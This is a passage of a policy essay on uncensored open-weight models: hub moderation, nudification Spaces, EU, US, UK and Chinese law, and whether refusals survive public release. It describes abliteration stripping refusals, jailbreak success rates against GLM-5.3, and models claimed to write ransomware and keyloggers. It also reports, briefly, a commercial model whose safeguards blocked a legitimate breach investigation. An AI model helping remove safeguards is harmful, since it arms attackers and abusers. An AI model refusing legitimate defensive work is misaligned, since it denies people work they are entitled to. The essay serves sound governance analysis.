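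Hugging Face also reserves the right to moderate kinds of content not on the list as machine learning changes. Its terms of service let it remove anything at its sole discretion, according to a summary by ConductAtlas.

### Three models under the policy

An uncensored general model, such as one of huihui-ai's abliterated versions of Qwen, is probably allowed. Its maker designed it to answer more questions, and hacking is only one subject people might ask about. It can write malware on request, but so can some models that nobody has abliterated. If Hugging Face applied the clause on malicious code to every model capable of writing it, it would have to delete many ordinary coding models. Stokel-Walker (2026) similarly points out in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, an article for the news site Transformer, that removing safeguards doesn't necessarily mean somebody designed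 the model for attacks.

A model advertised for attacks is much harder to defend, because its name and model card are evidence of its purpose. Its maker could still argue that the attacks are not "unauthorized", since companies hire testers to attack their systems with permission, a practice known as offensive security. A model card that describes such work might therefore be acceptable. Permission would not excuse a promise of ransomware, because the clause on malicious code has no exception for authorized use.

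Neutral quantised copies are the most awkward case. A redistributor who converts an uncensored general model to GGUF adds nothing the policy forbids, so if the original can stay, the copy can too. A copy of the attack model does almost everything the original does, so leaving it up would largely defeat the purpose of deleting the original. But the copy's page may have only a plain name and an empty model card, so a moderator may not recognise it from the page alone.

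It would make sense for a hub to treat a copy of a model the same way as the original. Staff could find many copies by checking the field where publishers declare the base model, but they would miss any whose publishers left it blank. A search by hash wouldn't find those either, because quantisation changes the file.

### The removal of a GLM-5.3 version

In early October 2026, Hugging Face removed a version of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 whose name included the words "abliterated for offensive cyber". On 11 November, Stokel-Walker reported that the account that made it, Audnai, still offered another abliterated GLM-5.3, for which visitors had to accept conditions, and an "unrestricted" version of Moonshot's Kimi K3.1. Audnai claimed that the remaining GLM-5.3 model refused only 7.5% of harmful requests.

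If the name was the problem, the decision about Audnai is consistent, but it is harder to explain what other accounts were allowed to keep. Stokel-Walker found several models that were still being advertised for offensive hacking, including versions of DeepSeek V4.1 and a huihui-ai collection. The makers of one GLM-5.3 derivative described it as "built for offensive cybersecurity" and claimed that in tests it had produced working ransomware and keyloggers, which secretly record what a person types. On a plain reading of the policy, that is a clearer breach than the deleted model's name.

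Hugging Face did not answer Stokel-Walker's questions about why it removed one model and not the others. Its staff described the company's approach to harm as "case-by-case" in a text on flagging models that predates the current policy. The company seems to act on the models people bring to its attention, though disagreement among moderators could also explain the outcome.

The deletion probably made little difference to a skilled attacker, because Z.ai's official GLM-5.3 is easy to misuse and provides most of the same ability to build exploits. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques in simulated tests. They work for Anthropic, which sells competing closed models, so the finding suits their employer, but CAISI also found gaps in the refusals of the earlier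 GLM-5.2. Stokel-Walker reports that GLM-5.3 built working exploits for known browser flaws in 12% of Anthropic's attempts.

### How GitHub and Civitai differ

GitHub's rule on sexual deepfakes is broader than Hugging Face's because it plainly covers tools. It bans projects that "encourage, promote, support, or suggest in any way" the use of AI tools to make sexual images of people without their consent, child sexual abuse material or terrorist propaganda. GitHub's staff judge a project in context, including how the owners configure and market it. Hugging Face's clause covers sexual content "created without explicit consent", which describes a finished picture better than an adapter that could produce one. Hugging Face has removed some such adapters anyway, so it seems to read the clause broadly.

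GitHub is more lenient with hacking tools. When it restricts security research that attackers could also use, it tries to keep the restriction temporary, contacts the owners where possible and lets them appeal. It recommends that owners add a disclaimer describing the possible harm. A temporary restriction suits code that exploits one flaw, because the code becomes less dangerous once people have installed a fix. An uncensored model doesn't become less dangerous in this way, because it can also help attackers exploit the next flaw.

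Civitai banned models of real people in May 2025 under pressure from payment processors, which had objected to some of its content, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. Civitai gave uploaders short notice before removing the models. Users organised on Discord to save them and reuploaded them to Hugging Face.

### Image tools that run on the hub

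Hugging Face can't control what people do with a model after they download it, but that is no excuse for what happens in Spaces, which run on the hub's own site. The company could filter requests, check the resulting images or switch off a Space for everyone at once, just as a closed developer could.

AI Forensics, a European non-profit, looked for such safeguards in three ways. On 25 June 2026 it collected up to 100 of the most-liked Spaces for each of 14 kinds of generative task, and had GLM-5.2 read the source code of those that produce images or video. Only 3% had any code to check the output, and none checked the user's prompt or picture. A language model can misread code, but only a very large error would change the conclusion.

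The researchers then tested whether the models behind the most prominent image-editing Spaces would themselves refuse. They gave each of the nine models an AI-generated picture of a person and a single plain request to make the person topless, and seven complied.

The third part measured demand. AI Forensics set up image-editing Spaces without any sexual branding and recorded what people submitted over a week. The Spaces returned only an error message instead of an image. After removing duplicates, the researchers had 1,081 submissions in 33 languages. The team used Google's Gemma 4 to sort them and checked a subset by hand.

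By these labels, about 790 requests were sexual, including about 50 that targeted a minor. Only 3.6% of the requests involved a recognisable public figure, so rules written mainly to protect celebrities would not cover most of the people affected. Some of the other people depicted may have been AI-generated.

AI Forensics calls the 73% share of sexual requests a lower bound, because Spaces that advertise sexual content would presumably attract more. But the figure could also be too high for ordinary Spaces. Every request failed, so somebody determined to undress a photograph may have tried several wordings, each counted separately, while somebody who wanted a background removed may have gone elsewhere after one error. The researchers deliberately collected no account data, so nobody can tell how many people made the requests. Even if the true share were half as large, Hugging Face would be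 running a service that many people use for something its own policy forbids.

In IBTimes UK's *Hugging Face Exposed as Hub for AI Deepfake Nudes*, lead researcher Paul Bouchaud says that the company applies no platform-level safeguards and leaves them to each Space's developer. The non-profit AI Forensics wants Hugging Face to filter prompts and screen the images. In August, it added that it had built a prototype that automatically tests whether a Space can produce such images, and had used it to find Spaces that can, which makes it difficult to argue that the hub is too large to check. A member of the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026) wrote to Hugging Face on 30 July to ask what review, if any, a Space had to pass before it became public.

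Enforcement against downloadable adapters has also been patchy. In June 2026, Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* identified one user with more than a dozen adapters for making fake nude pictures of people in and around politics. Hugging Face had deleted some similar tools the year before, after press reports, but most of the uploaders in Transformer's earlier investigation still appeared to have their accounts.

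### Whether removal helps

The best argument for removal is that it hinders people who wouldn't go to much trouble to get a model without safeguards. Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could strip out safeguards themselves, but that there is a gap between doing so and distributing the result to everyone. The gap is narrow for a small model, because Heretic can remove the safeguards in minutes. For a model as large as GLM-5.3, someone has to rent expensive hardware first, so a finished copy saves much more effort. Nobody seems to have measured how many people give up when a hub removes a model.

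Removal could also harm defenders. When Hugging Face investigated the break-in of July 2026, it first gave the attackers' logs to a commercial model, whose safeguards blocked the work because they didn't distinguish investigators from attackers. The company then used GLM-5.2 on its own servers, according to The Indian Express' *Hugging Face confirms data breach by AI agent*. This is a good argument for having capable open-weight models but a weaker one for hosting uncensored derivatives, because the account mentions only GLM-5.2 itself, not a version with its refusals removed.

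Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who created Heretic, says that abliteration "turns a model into an answering machine" and nothing more. Andy Arditi, whose 2024 research with colleagues underlies the technique, told Stokel-Walker that he felt "a bit torn".

People who oppose takedowns also warn that banned models will move to less visible sites. After Civitai's ban, the models in 404 Media's report moved to Hugging Face, a larger and more respectable site whose existing rule against non-consensual sexual content had little effect. The ban may still have reduced the supply. Hugging Face received about 5,000 of the models, while Hawkins and colleagues had counted more than 34,000 variants depicting real people, most of them on Civitai. The two counts don't cover exactly the same models, and others may have gone to places that journalists didn't search. Still, if the two largest hubs enforced similar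 rules, an archiving effort like this one would have a harder time finding a host.

A more serious worry is how much power this gives one company. Hugging Face hosted more than 2.9 million models in July 2026, and a researcher whose work it deletes loses the place where most people would look for it. ConductAtlas points out that the clause letting Hugging Face moderate new kinds of content defines no criteria. Users can complain by email, but it would be easier to judge whether the company treats them fairly if it explained decisions such as the GLM-5.3 removal.

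Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, now has a say in those decisions. It confirmed on 3 September 2026 that it was buying Hugging Face for $12.93 billion and promised to leave the hub open, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia confirms it is buying Hugging Face for $12.93bn and promises to leave it open* (2026). That promise doesn't settle which models the hub will host. Nvidia profits when people run models on its chips, which gives it a reason to keep the rules loose. But it is also a much larger target for lawsuits and political pressure than Hugging Face was alone, which could push it to tighten them.

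### Acting on the largest redistributors

Three accounts published about half of the compressed uncensored copies that 10a Labs counted, so closing those accounts would be an efficient way to reduce the supply in the short run. But popular models tend to have copies in many accounts, so most of these models would probably remain available in some form, and other people could easily make new copies.

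The closures would also mainly affect the models that are generally weakest at hacking, because quantised copies matter most for models small enough to run at home. People who want an uncensored GLM-5.3 are more likely to rent a server or pay a hosting service. Everyone who relies on these accounts for ordinary models would lose that source.

Hugging Face could get some of the benefit with less effort by asking the big redistributors not to convert models it has removed, and to take down the copies they have. The policy already allows staff to ask users for changes. Mradermacher's request system is partly automated, so it could check each request against a list of deleted repositories. This wouldn't affect the thousands of uncensored general models that the policy seems to permit, and the maker of a removed model could still upload a compressed version. But a model deleted for advertising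 attacks would be less likely to come back a day later as a neutral-looking GGUF file.

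## Who is answerable in law for a modified model

A hub can delete a modified model under its own rules, but the person who made it can be fined or prosecuted only under the law. Up to five people or companies may have handled such a model by the time it does harm. The original developer trained and released it. A modifier changed the weights, for example to remove refusals, and a redistributor repackaged the result. A hub hosted the files, and a deployer used the model, perhaps in a customer chatbot. Most AI laws cover only some of these roles, and they often omit the modifier.

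### What the EU asks of a model's provider

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can handle many kinds of task. The Act defines these models without a numerical threshold, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add a rough test. A model normally counts if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. Training a model with one billion weights on a large amount of data takes about that much computation, so most well-known open-weight language models qualify.

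The duties fall on the provider, which is whoever develops a model, or pays someone else to develop it, and places it on the EU market under their own name in the course of a commercial activity. Uploading a model to a public hub counts as placing it on the market, even if the model is free and the provider is outside the EU.

A provider must:

- document how it trained and tested the model, for the EU's AI Office
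- give information about the model to companies that build on it
- have a policy for complying with copyright law
- publish a summary of the training data
- appoint a representative in the EU if it is based elsewhere.

None of these duties requires a model to refuse anything. Under the Act's rules for models, providers must reduce a model's risks only if it is classed as having "systemic risk", a category for the most advanced models. The Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and the Commission can add other models to the category. Providers of systemic-risk models must also evaluate them, assess their risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattacks.

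### The exemption for open-source releases

Providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence don't have to prepare the documentation, inform companies that build on the model or appoint a representative. They still need the copyright policy and the data summary, because public weights reveal little about the training data. The exemption doesn't apply to models with systemic risk.

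Many open-weight models fail the licence test. The European Commission rules out licences that forbid commercial use or add restrictions above a certain number of users. Llama 4's licence has such a limit, but the Apache licence on Gemma 4 and Muse Glimmer does not. A licence can still forbid specific dangerous uses, as long as the restrictions are proportionate and don't single out users unfairly.

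Gating is also compatible with the exemption, but the Commission treats collecting personal data as a form of payment unless it is strictly for security and brings no commercial gain. A developer could therefore check applicants' identities and keep the exemption, but might lose it by adding their email addresses to a marketing list.

The Commission justifies the exemption partly by saying that a model is already highly transparent if its weights, structure and instructions for use are public. This argument is weak for safety tuning, because public weights let outsiders run their own tests but don't show what the developer tested or found. Z.ai, for example, published no safeguard results for GLM-5.2. Without the exemption, a provider would have to document such tests for the AI Office, though it would not have to publish the documents.

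### When a modifier becomes a provider

Under the AI Act, a modified model can count as a new model, but the Act doesn't specify when the modifier becomes its provider. The European Commission considers the modifier a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative test is whether the modification took more than a third of the computing used to train the original.

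For ordinary language models, the Commission estimates training compute with a simple formula:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here P is the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. Suppose a developer used 10²⁵ operations to train a model with 70 billion weights. The threshold is a third of that, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Tuning all the weights on one million tokens takes 6 × 70 billion × 1 million, or about 4.2 × 10¹⁷ operations, which is about one eight-millionth of the threshold.

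| Change to the 70-billion-weight model | Training tokens | Operations | Compared with the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abliteration | None | Almost none | Far below |
| Short tuning run | 1 million | 4.2 × 10¹⁷ | 8 million times less |
| Run as long as O'Brien and colleagues' attack | 305 million | 1.3 × 10²⁰ | 26,000 times less |
| Run that reaches the threshold | 7.9 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | Equal |

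The number of weights appears in both calculations and cancels out, so for anyone who tunes the whole model, the test is whether they used a third as many tokens as the original developer. Training an adapter takes somewhat less computing than the formula gives, which puts it even further below the threshold.

If a modifier neither knows nor can estimate how much computing the developer used, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other. The second figure can be much stricter than a third of the actual amount. If the developer used 9 × 10²⁴ operations but kept this secret, the threshold could fall from 3 × 10²⁴ to 3.3 × 10²². Even so, a modifier would have to train a 70-billion-weight model on about 79 billion tokens to reach the lower threshold.

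Modifiers who cross the threshold have to document only their own changes and the data they added. If the original model had systemic risk, however, they must notify the Commission and meet all the duties for such models.

### What the compute test misses

The test measures how much computing a modification took, which doesn't reliably show how much it changed the model's safety. Abliteration can remove most refusals without a training run, so whoever does it falls far below the threshold. Training an adapter to produce nude pictures of one woman also takes very little computing. But a laboratory that used trillions of tokens to teach a model Finnish and Estonian could become a provider, even if the model's refusals were undamaged.

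Merges may cause the opposite problem. The European Commission says that a merged model's total should include the computing used to train the weights that went into it. On a literal reading, averaging two models trained with 6 × 10²⁴ operations each gives a model with 1.2 × 10²⁵, above the level at which the Act presumes systemic risk, though the merge itself might take minutes on one computer. If both models came from the same base, the total would also count the base's training twice, and the Commission doesn't explain how to handle this.

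The Commission chose compute because it wanted a test that many different people could easily apply to themselves, and because it thought a complete list of the relevant abilities would be unworkable. Compute combines the size of the model and the amount of training data in one number that developers can usually estimate. Making the threshold relative also avoids discouraging people from modifying small models. The Commission acknowledges that compute is an imperfect substitute for capability and that few modifications currently reach the threshold, and it says it may change the approach.

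There is also a good case for exempting small modifiers. Hubs hold thousands of original uncensored models and far more ordinary derivatives. Requiring each maker to write technical documentation and a copyright policy would mostly burden people whose changes are harmless. A hobbyist could not realistically meet the duties for systemic risk, such as running evaluations and reporting incidents, which suit a company with a safety team.

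But that argument supports lighter duties for modifiers, not a full exemption. The Act could, for example, require anyone who deliberately removes a model's refusals to say so on the modified model's page and to name the original model. This would take a few minutes and help people further along the chain, who may not know that their application runs on an uncensored model.

Someone who removes refusals also can't be sure of escaping the rules. The one-third compute threshold is only an indicator of whether a modification significantly changed the model, including its systemic risk. Making a very capable hacking model comply with every request could arguably be such a change. However, the European Commission's *General FAQ* specifies the one-third test as the case in which a modifier becomes a provider, and calls such cases exceptional. The Commission would therefore struggle to justify a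 case against someone who had merely abliterated a model. Its guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

If the modifier isn't responsible, the original developer may be. The Commission justifies the threshold partly by saying that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the systemic risk. This implies that a provider should be able to foresee the effects of many smaller modifications, and removing refusals is about as predictable as a modification can be. The developer of an open-weight model with systemic risk would therefore be unwise to assess only the version that still refuses.

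### Redistributors, hubs and deployers

A redistributor who converts an uncensored model to GGUF does no training. Placing a model on the market means making it available in the EU for the first time, so repackaging one that is already available there probably doesn't count. Under the rules for general-purpose models, mradermacher therefore seems to have no duties for its compressed copies.

The European Commission gives only one example involving hubs, in which a company uploads a model to a repository hosted by another company and the uploader is the provider. Under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, a hub isn't generally liable for illegal files it doesn't know about, but it must let people report them and must act quickly once it knows. These duties help only if the file is illegal, and an uncensored general-purpose language model usually isn't.

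Deployers have duties for the system they build around a model. The home insurer that trains an adapter on 20,000 customer conversations of 500 tokens each uses 10 million tokens. If the original developer used 15 trillion, the insurer is 500,000 times below the modifier threshold. It must tell customers that they are talking to an AI system if this isn't obvious, but the rules for models don't require it to repeat the developer's safety tests after tuning.

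A developer outside the EU can clearly exclude the EU market when it releases a model. If the insurer builds that model into a chatbot and offers it to European customers anyway, the Commission treats the insurer as the model's provider in this case too. A firm should therefore check whether a model's licence excludes the EU before downloading it.

The AI Act also does not determine who pays when a model causes damage. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI, that goes on the market after 9 December 2026. A business that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it, takes on the manufacturer's liability. The directive has no compute threshold, so it could cover a company that sells access to an abliterated model, though a court would have to decide whether the change was substantial. The directive excludes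 free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, which probably protects most hobbyists.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, test a model, order the provider to reduce risks or withdraw the model, and fine the provider up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

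Withdrawal is a strong measure against a closed service because the provider can switch it off. With open weights, an order could remove the model from the developer's repository but not delete the copies. The Commission has more influence before release. It says the AI Office encourages providers to cooperate informally while training a model.

Providers that placed a model on the market before 2 August 2025, such as Llama 3.3 or Gemma 3, have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission also doesn't require them to retrain these older models, or make them unlearn anything, if that is impossible or would be a disproportionate burden.

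A July 2026 amendment to the Act changed who supervises AI systems, the products built on models. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a law firm's summary, the AI Office alone now supervises most systems whose model and product come from the same company or group. It can inspect premises and impose repeated penalty payments. A chatbot that one company builds on another's modified model generally falls to a national authority. UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*, which relays a report by Politico, says that Austria, Belgium and Croatia still had no regulator 15 months after the deadline, and that the appointments in 11 other countries were temporary.

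### The ban on intimate deepfakes and child abuse material

The same amendment added two bans, in force since 2 December 2026, that depend on what a system does and what it is for, with no compute threshold. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) quotes the text. The first ban covers AI systems that generate or alter realistic material showing an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's explicit consent. The second covers systems that generate or alter child sexual abuse material. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Systems already on the market are not exempt, according to *EU AI Act prohibited practices*, an independent guide.

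The bans apply to a provider if the provider intends the system to make such material, or if this outcome is foreseeable and reproducible and the provider hasn't taken reasonable measures to prevent it. A deployer breaks the bans only by using a system to make such material, so a designer who uses a poorly protected image editor to change the colour of a sofa doesn't break them.

The introduction to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) lists measures that a provider could take, including cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering prompts and outputs, and acting on reports of misuse. Only the first two affect the weights that users download.

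It is unclear how much open-weight developers must do about people who remove these safeguards. Under the regulation, measures should take account of foreseeable ways to bypass them "without significant technical modification". A trick prompt needs no modification, but abliteration is harder to classify because it edits many of the model's matrices, yet takes only a few minutes with a free tool. Developers don't have to guard against abliteration in advance if it counts as significant modification. Otherwise, the developer of an open image model might have to make its refusals survive abliteration, which nobody can yet do reliably.

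The regulation makes this second reading less demanding because it requires only measures in line with the state of the art. When people get around a safeguard, the corrections expected of a provider also depend on how it released the system, and the text specifically mentions open-source releases. A developer that can't recall its weights might reasonably add better safeguards to the next version and warn users about the old one.

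The bans are much stricter on modifiers than the compute test is. Someone who builds a nudification website on an open image model can be its provider even if the adapter took an hour to train. A Hugging Face Space that undresses people in photographs also seems a clear case, since it has an interface and any visitor can use it. Very few of the popular Spaces that AI Forensics examined had code to check their output, and their developers now have a legal reason to add it.

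The bans less clearly cover an adapter uploaded as a bare file, because they apply to systems and the file does nothing until somebody combines it with a base model and software. If uploading adapters isn't covered, the thousands of files depicting real people that moved from Civitai to Hugging Face could stay up under this law, although other laws may apply to them. The Commission's draft guidelines on the bans are open for comment until 8 January 2027 and would be more useful if they settled this point.

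The bans have other limits. The ban on child abuse material relies on a definition from a 2011 directive that concerns visual material and live performances, so it probably doesn't cover the written stories that the Financial Times got from a modified Gemma 3. The AI Act's duties for deployers don't apply to people who use a system privately and non-professionally, so making fake nudes of a neighbour at home is mainly a matter for criminal law.

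EU lawmakers have also provisionally agreed to extend the EU's child abuse offences to AI-generated material, according to MLex's *EU lawmakers broaden definition of child sexual abuse crimes*. The new directive still needed formal adoption when EUbusiness published *Agreement on EU rules to combat child sexual abuse*.

On the first day of the bans, the Commission acted against app distributors rather than model makers. According to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026), it used the Digital Services Act to ask Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta how they prevent the spread of nudification apps. Hugging Face was not on the list. The same day, nine of the ten most popular undressing websites in the EU were still accessible, according to research by the think tank Agora Digitale Transformation, cited by UA.News.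 These sites had not closed in advance out of fear of a fine, though one day is too short to judge the law.

People and organisations can complain to the authorities or go directly to court, so victims don't have to wait for the Commission. This could matter most for private individuals, since few of the requests AI Forensics recorded involved public figures.

### US federal advice and state laws

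In July 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the US president on telecommunications, recommended against restricting open model weights for the time being. It advised the government to collect evidence about their risks and be ready to act if the evidence changed. President Biden had requested this advice in an executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025, so the advice is now mainly of historical interest. It also predates the models that have made hacking the main worry about open weights.

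The federal Take It Down Act of May 2025 covers some of the images people make with modified models. It made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and it requires platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. A person who posts a fake nude is answerable under the Act, but it wasn't written for the person who trained and shared the adapter. A woman could use it to have 50 images removed one at a time while the adapter used to make them stays online.

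California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, regulates developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Before releasing such a model, a developer must publish a report on it. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and follow it, or risk a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. These duties also apply when a developer releases the weights, because the law counts making a model available for others to modify or copy as deploying it.

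California's threshold is ten times higher than the EU's for systemic risk. A developer would have the heaviest duties in Europe for a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, and none for it under this Californian law. Fine-tuning by the developer counts towards the total, but a person becomes a frontier developer only if their own computing reaches the threshold. Our modifier with one million tokens uses about one 240-millionth of that amount. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, also focuses on the largest developers.

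Members of Congress have taken more interest in abliterated models this year. NCITE demonstrated some to House members in late April 2026, before its September demonstration. Andy Ogles, a Republican from Tennessee, said afterwards that he was frightened by how readily available such software was "on kind of the black market", according to WXXI News. Many of these models are on Hugging Face, where anyone can find them with an ordinary search. That makes them easier to regulate than goods on a real black market, because the host is a known company.

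A law aimed at hubs would still not cover the tools for making new copies. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann told NPR that he is working to keep one such tool, Heretic, available even if platforms take down abliterated models. Congress could try to ban Heretic, but it is software for editing a model, and researchers and security companies have lawful reasons to use it.

### UK offences and Chinese recommendations

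In the Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in February 2025, the UK government proposed making it a crime, punishable by up to five years in prison, to make, adapt, possess or supply an AI image generator designed to produce child sexual abuse images. This would cover more of the supply chain than the EU's rules do. It would apply to people who modify or redistribute such a model, and also to people who download it but never generate an image.

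The offence depends on what somebody made or adapted the model for. It doesn't cover a general image model, even if a user could misuse it, or a general-purpose abliterated language model. Prosecutors would have a strong case where an adapter was trained on abuse images, because the training data shows its purpose. Purpose would be harder to prove for a model that combines ordinary adapters, since each has another possible use. The main evidence might then be the file's name, its description and the user's messages.

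China's binding rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to companies that offer a service to the public in mainland China, so they concentrate on deployers. For open models, the national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, recommends that developers and open-source communities work together more closely on disclosing risks, defining prohibited uses and clarifying who has which security obligations, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026).

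These aims are sensible, and they matter outside China because about half of new uncensored models start from Chinese ones. But recommending that obligations be clarified doesn't assign them to anyone. Z.ai, whose staff helped write the framework, could publish a list of prohibited uses with its next GLM model. If somebody in Europe then abliterated the model and uploaded it to an American hub, TC260's advice would not oblige anyone to remove it.

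## Can safety tuning on public weights be trusted?

The law rarely requires anyone to keep a language model's refusals intact, so people who rely on them need other reasons to trust them. Whether those reasons are good enough depends on what the refusals are for. A parent may want a homework helper that won't give a child dangerous advice, a firm may want its customised chatbot to behave as well as the original, and a government may want to stop criminals from getting help with an attack. The same safety tuning can be good enough for the parent but nearly useless to the government.

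### Relying on the official file or on a derivative

The parent has the easiest case. If every file matches the developer's published hashes, the model should refuse about as often as it did in the developer's tests. The child may still get a bad answer occasionally, but probably isn't trying hard to get past the refusals.

The parent does have to watch for corrections. A company can fix a closed model for everyone at once, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that open-weight developers cannot guarantee that anyone will install an update. Someone who downloaded a model in March may still be running the faulty version in December.

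A firm that builds on a derivative has less reason to trust the safety tuning. Tse and colleagues describe two kinds of accident in a framework published in November 2026 by Z.ai and Concordia AI, a social enterprise working on AI safety. Ordinary tuning can weaken a model's refusals, as could happen to the home insurer. A flaw in a popular base model can also affect many products at once. If a school, a bank and a clinic all build chatbots on one model, a single jailbreak may work on all three.

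Tse and colleagues advise developers to retest a model after any material change to its training, structure, tools or method of release. This is good advice for firms too, because connecting a chatbot to a payment system makes a failed refusal much more damaging, even if the weights haven't changed. A firm that has tested its finished product can reasonably rely on the model's refusals for ordinary customers, most of whom aren't attackers.

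### The argument about deliberate misuse

Preventing deliberate misuse is much harder, because the people who want to misuse a model will try to remove its refusals. The argument against relying on refusals for this purpose has four premises:

1. Anyone who holds the weights can remove the refusals cheaply.
2. People who would misuse the resulting model can obtain it.
3. Nobody can recall the copies once they are public.
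4. The refusals were what kept those people from a real capability that they couldn't easily get elsewhere.

If all four are true, a developer deciding whether to release a model's weights should assess the risk of deliberate misuse as though someone had already removed the model's refusals.

The developer can still release the weights if the model would be safe without its refusals. Suppose two models both refuse every request for help with a nerve agent, and so get the same score on a refusal test. With the refusals removed, one gives vague and mistaken answers and the other gives a procedure that works. Only the first would be safe to release as far as nerve agents are concerned.

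### The hardware and skill that large models need

Removing refusals takes minutes on a small or medium-sized model, but the largest models need expensive hardware and more skill. Tse and colleagues divide the people who might misuse a model into four groups:

| Group | What they can do |
|---|---|
| Ordinary users | Run a model with existing software and published jailbreaks |
| Skilled developers | Train adapters or edit weights on a single server |
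| Professional teams | Tune a whole model and build agents around it |
| Well-resourced actors | Draw on money, data and hardware comparable to a developer's |

They conclude that the misuse risk from the largest open-weight models is concentrated among well-resourced actors, but acknowledge that a professional team can remove the refusals and publish the modified model for ordinary users. If the hardware and engineering cost the team $20,000 and 2,000 people use the model, that is $10 per person, and the users pay none of it.

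They still need a way to run the model. Noam Schwartz, whose company Alice tests AI models for safety, told WXXI News that a $400 laptop is now enough to remove a model's safeguards. That can't be true of a model with hundreds of billions of weights, but people can pay a hosting service to run one.

A model's size therefore limits who can make the first uncensored copy and may delay it, but probably not for long. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August 2026, and by early October Hugging Face had removed a version that somebody had abliterated for hacking.

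### Friction and casual misuse

Extra effort does deter some people. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that many users lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards, and that takedowns by hubs are "a significant barrier to many casual malicious users".

How much extra effort helps depends on the type of harm. Suppose 1,000 people would make fake nudes of a classmate if it took one minute, but 900 of them would give up if it took an afternoon. The extra effort would prevent most of the harm. For a biological attack, the main danger comes from a few people who might be willing to spend months on it. An afternoon's delay would stop hardly any of them, and a single success could be catastrophic.

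Most of this friction comes from hubs, hardware and cost, not from refusals. Refusals help when someone impulsively asks the official model for something harmful and then drops the idea. But anyone can avoid them by searching for one of the thousands of public uncensored copies.

Determined misusers can therefore obtain an uncensored model, while casual ones are less likely to. A developer could reasonably credit refusals with preventing some impulsive misuse, but should not rely on them to stop someone planning an attack.

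### Irreversible release and later models

A company can publish a closed model's weights later, but it can't take them back once they are public. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) describes open-weight models as having "no undo button".

This gives developers a reason to wait when they are unsure about a model. Suppose a better test for dangerous biology skills will be ready in six months. If the developer waits and the result is reassuring, users have lost six months of access. But if the developer releases the model now and the result is bad, it can't do anything about the copies people already have.

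One objection is that better models will soon replace old ones, so a bad release matters only for a while. This is fairly convincing for hacking, because defenders can fix the flaws that an old model can find and use newer models to look for others. But organisations that never update their software will remain exposed.

The objection is weaker for biology. Mcmurchie (2026) argues in *You can't patch yesterday's AI* that some capabilities "will be just as deadly in 2035 as they are today". The piece is a short forum post that presents no new evidence, but its basic point is sound, because people don't get security updates the way computers do. Vaccines and checks on synthetic DNA orders could still make a known method less dangerous.

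Replacement also doesn't help if the old model can already do what an attacker needs. Someone who wants one working procedure, for example, has no reason to upgrade. And if people abandon an old open model for a newer, more capable one, anyone misusing the old model can switch too.

### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the difference between two amounts of expected harm:

marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it

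Without the release, people would still have closed models, older open models, textbooks and search engines. As Tse and colleagues note, a new model adds very little risk if it only does what people can already do easily with other tools.

Attackers can often get past closed models' safeguards in a few attempts. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* mentions a September 2026 revelation that Anthropic's Claude had been used in ways that could support biological weapons work. An open model that gives the same help might therefore seem to add little risk.

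But an attacker may need sustained help, not just one harmful answer. To get, say, 200 answers from a closed model over several weeks, the attacker has to send hundreds of suspicious requests to a company that may notice them and close the account. If the attacker downloads a model instead, nobody else sees the requests.

Casper and colleagues say it is unclear how much risk open-weight models add compared with closed ones. Tse and colleagues find that most evaluations still don't compare a model systematically with the tools people already have.

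Comparing each release only with the one before can also hide a large total increase in risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that small increases can add up even if each release looks acceptable. For example, if each new open model scores four points more than the last on a 100-point test of attack skills, no single release looks alarming, but after five releases the score is 20 points higher. A developer could avoid this by also comparing its model with what was available at a fixed date, such as two years earlier.

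Low marginal risk can be a good reason to release a model, but it doesn't make the model's refusals more reliable. If people can easily find the same harmful help through a web search, releasing the model would add little risk even if nobody had trained it to refuse. If that help is hard to get elsewhere, the developer has to assume that a determined attacker will remove the refusals.

The argument therefore holds for determined attackers whenever the model has a dangerous ability that is hard to find elsewhere. Refusal tests can't show whether a particular model has such an ability.

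### What openness offers in return

Most of the benefits of open weights don't depend on refusals, so a developer can accept the whole argument and still have good reasons to publish a model.

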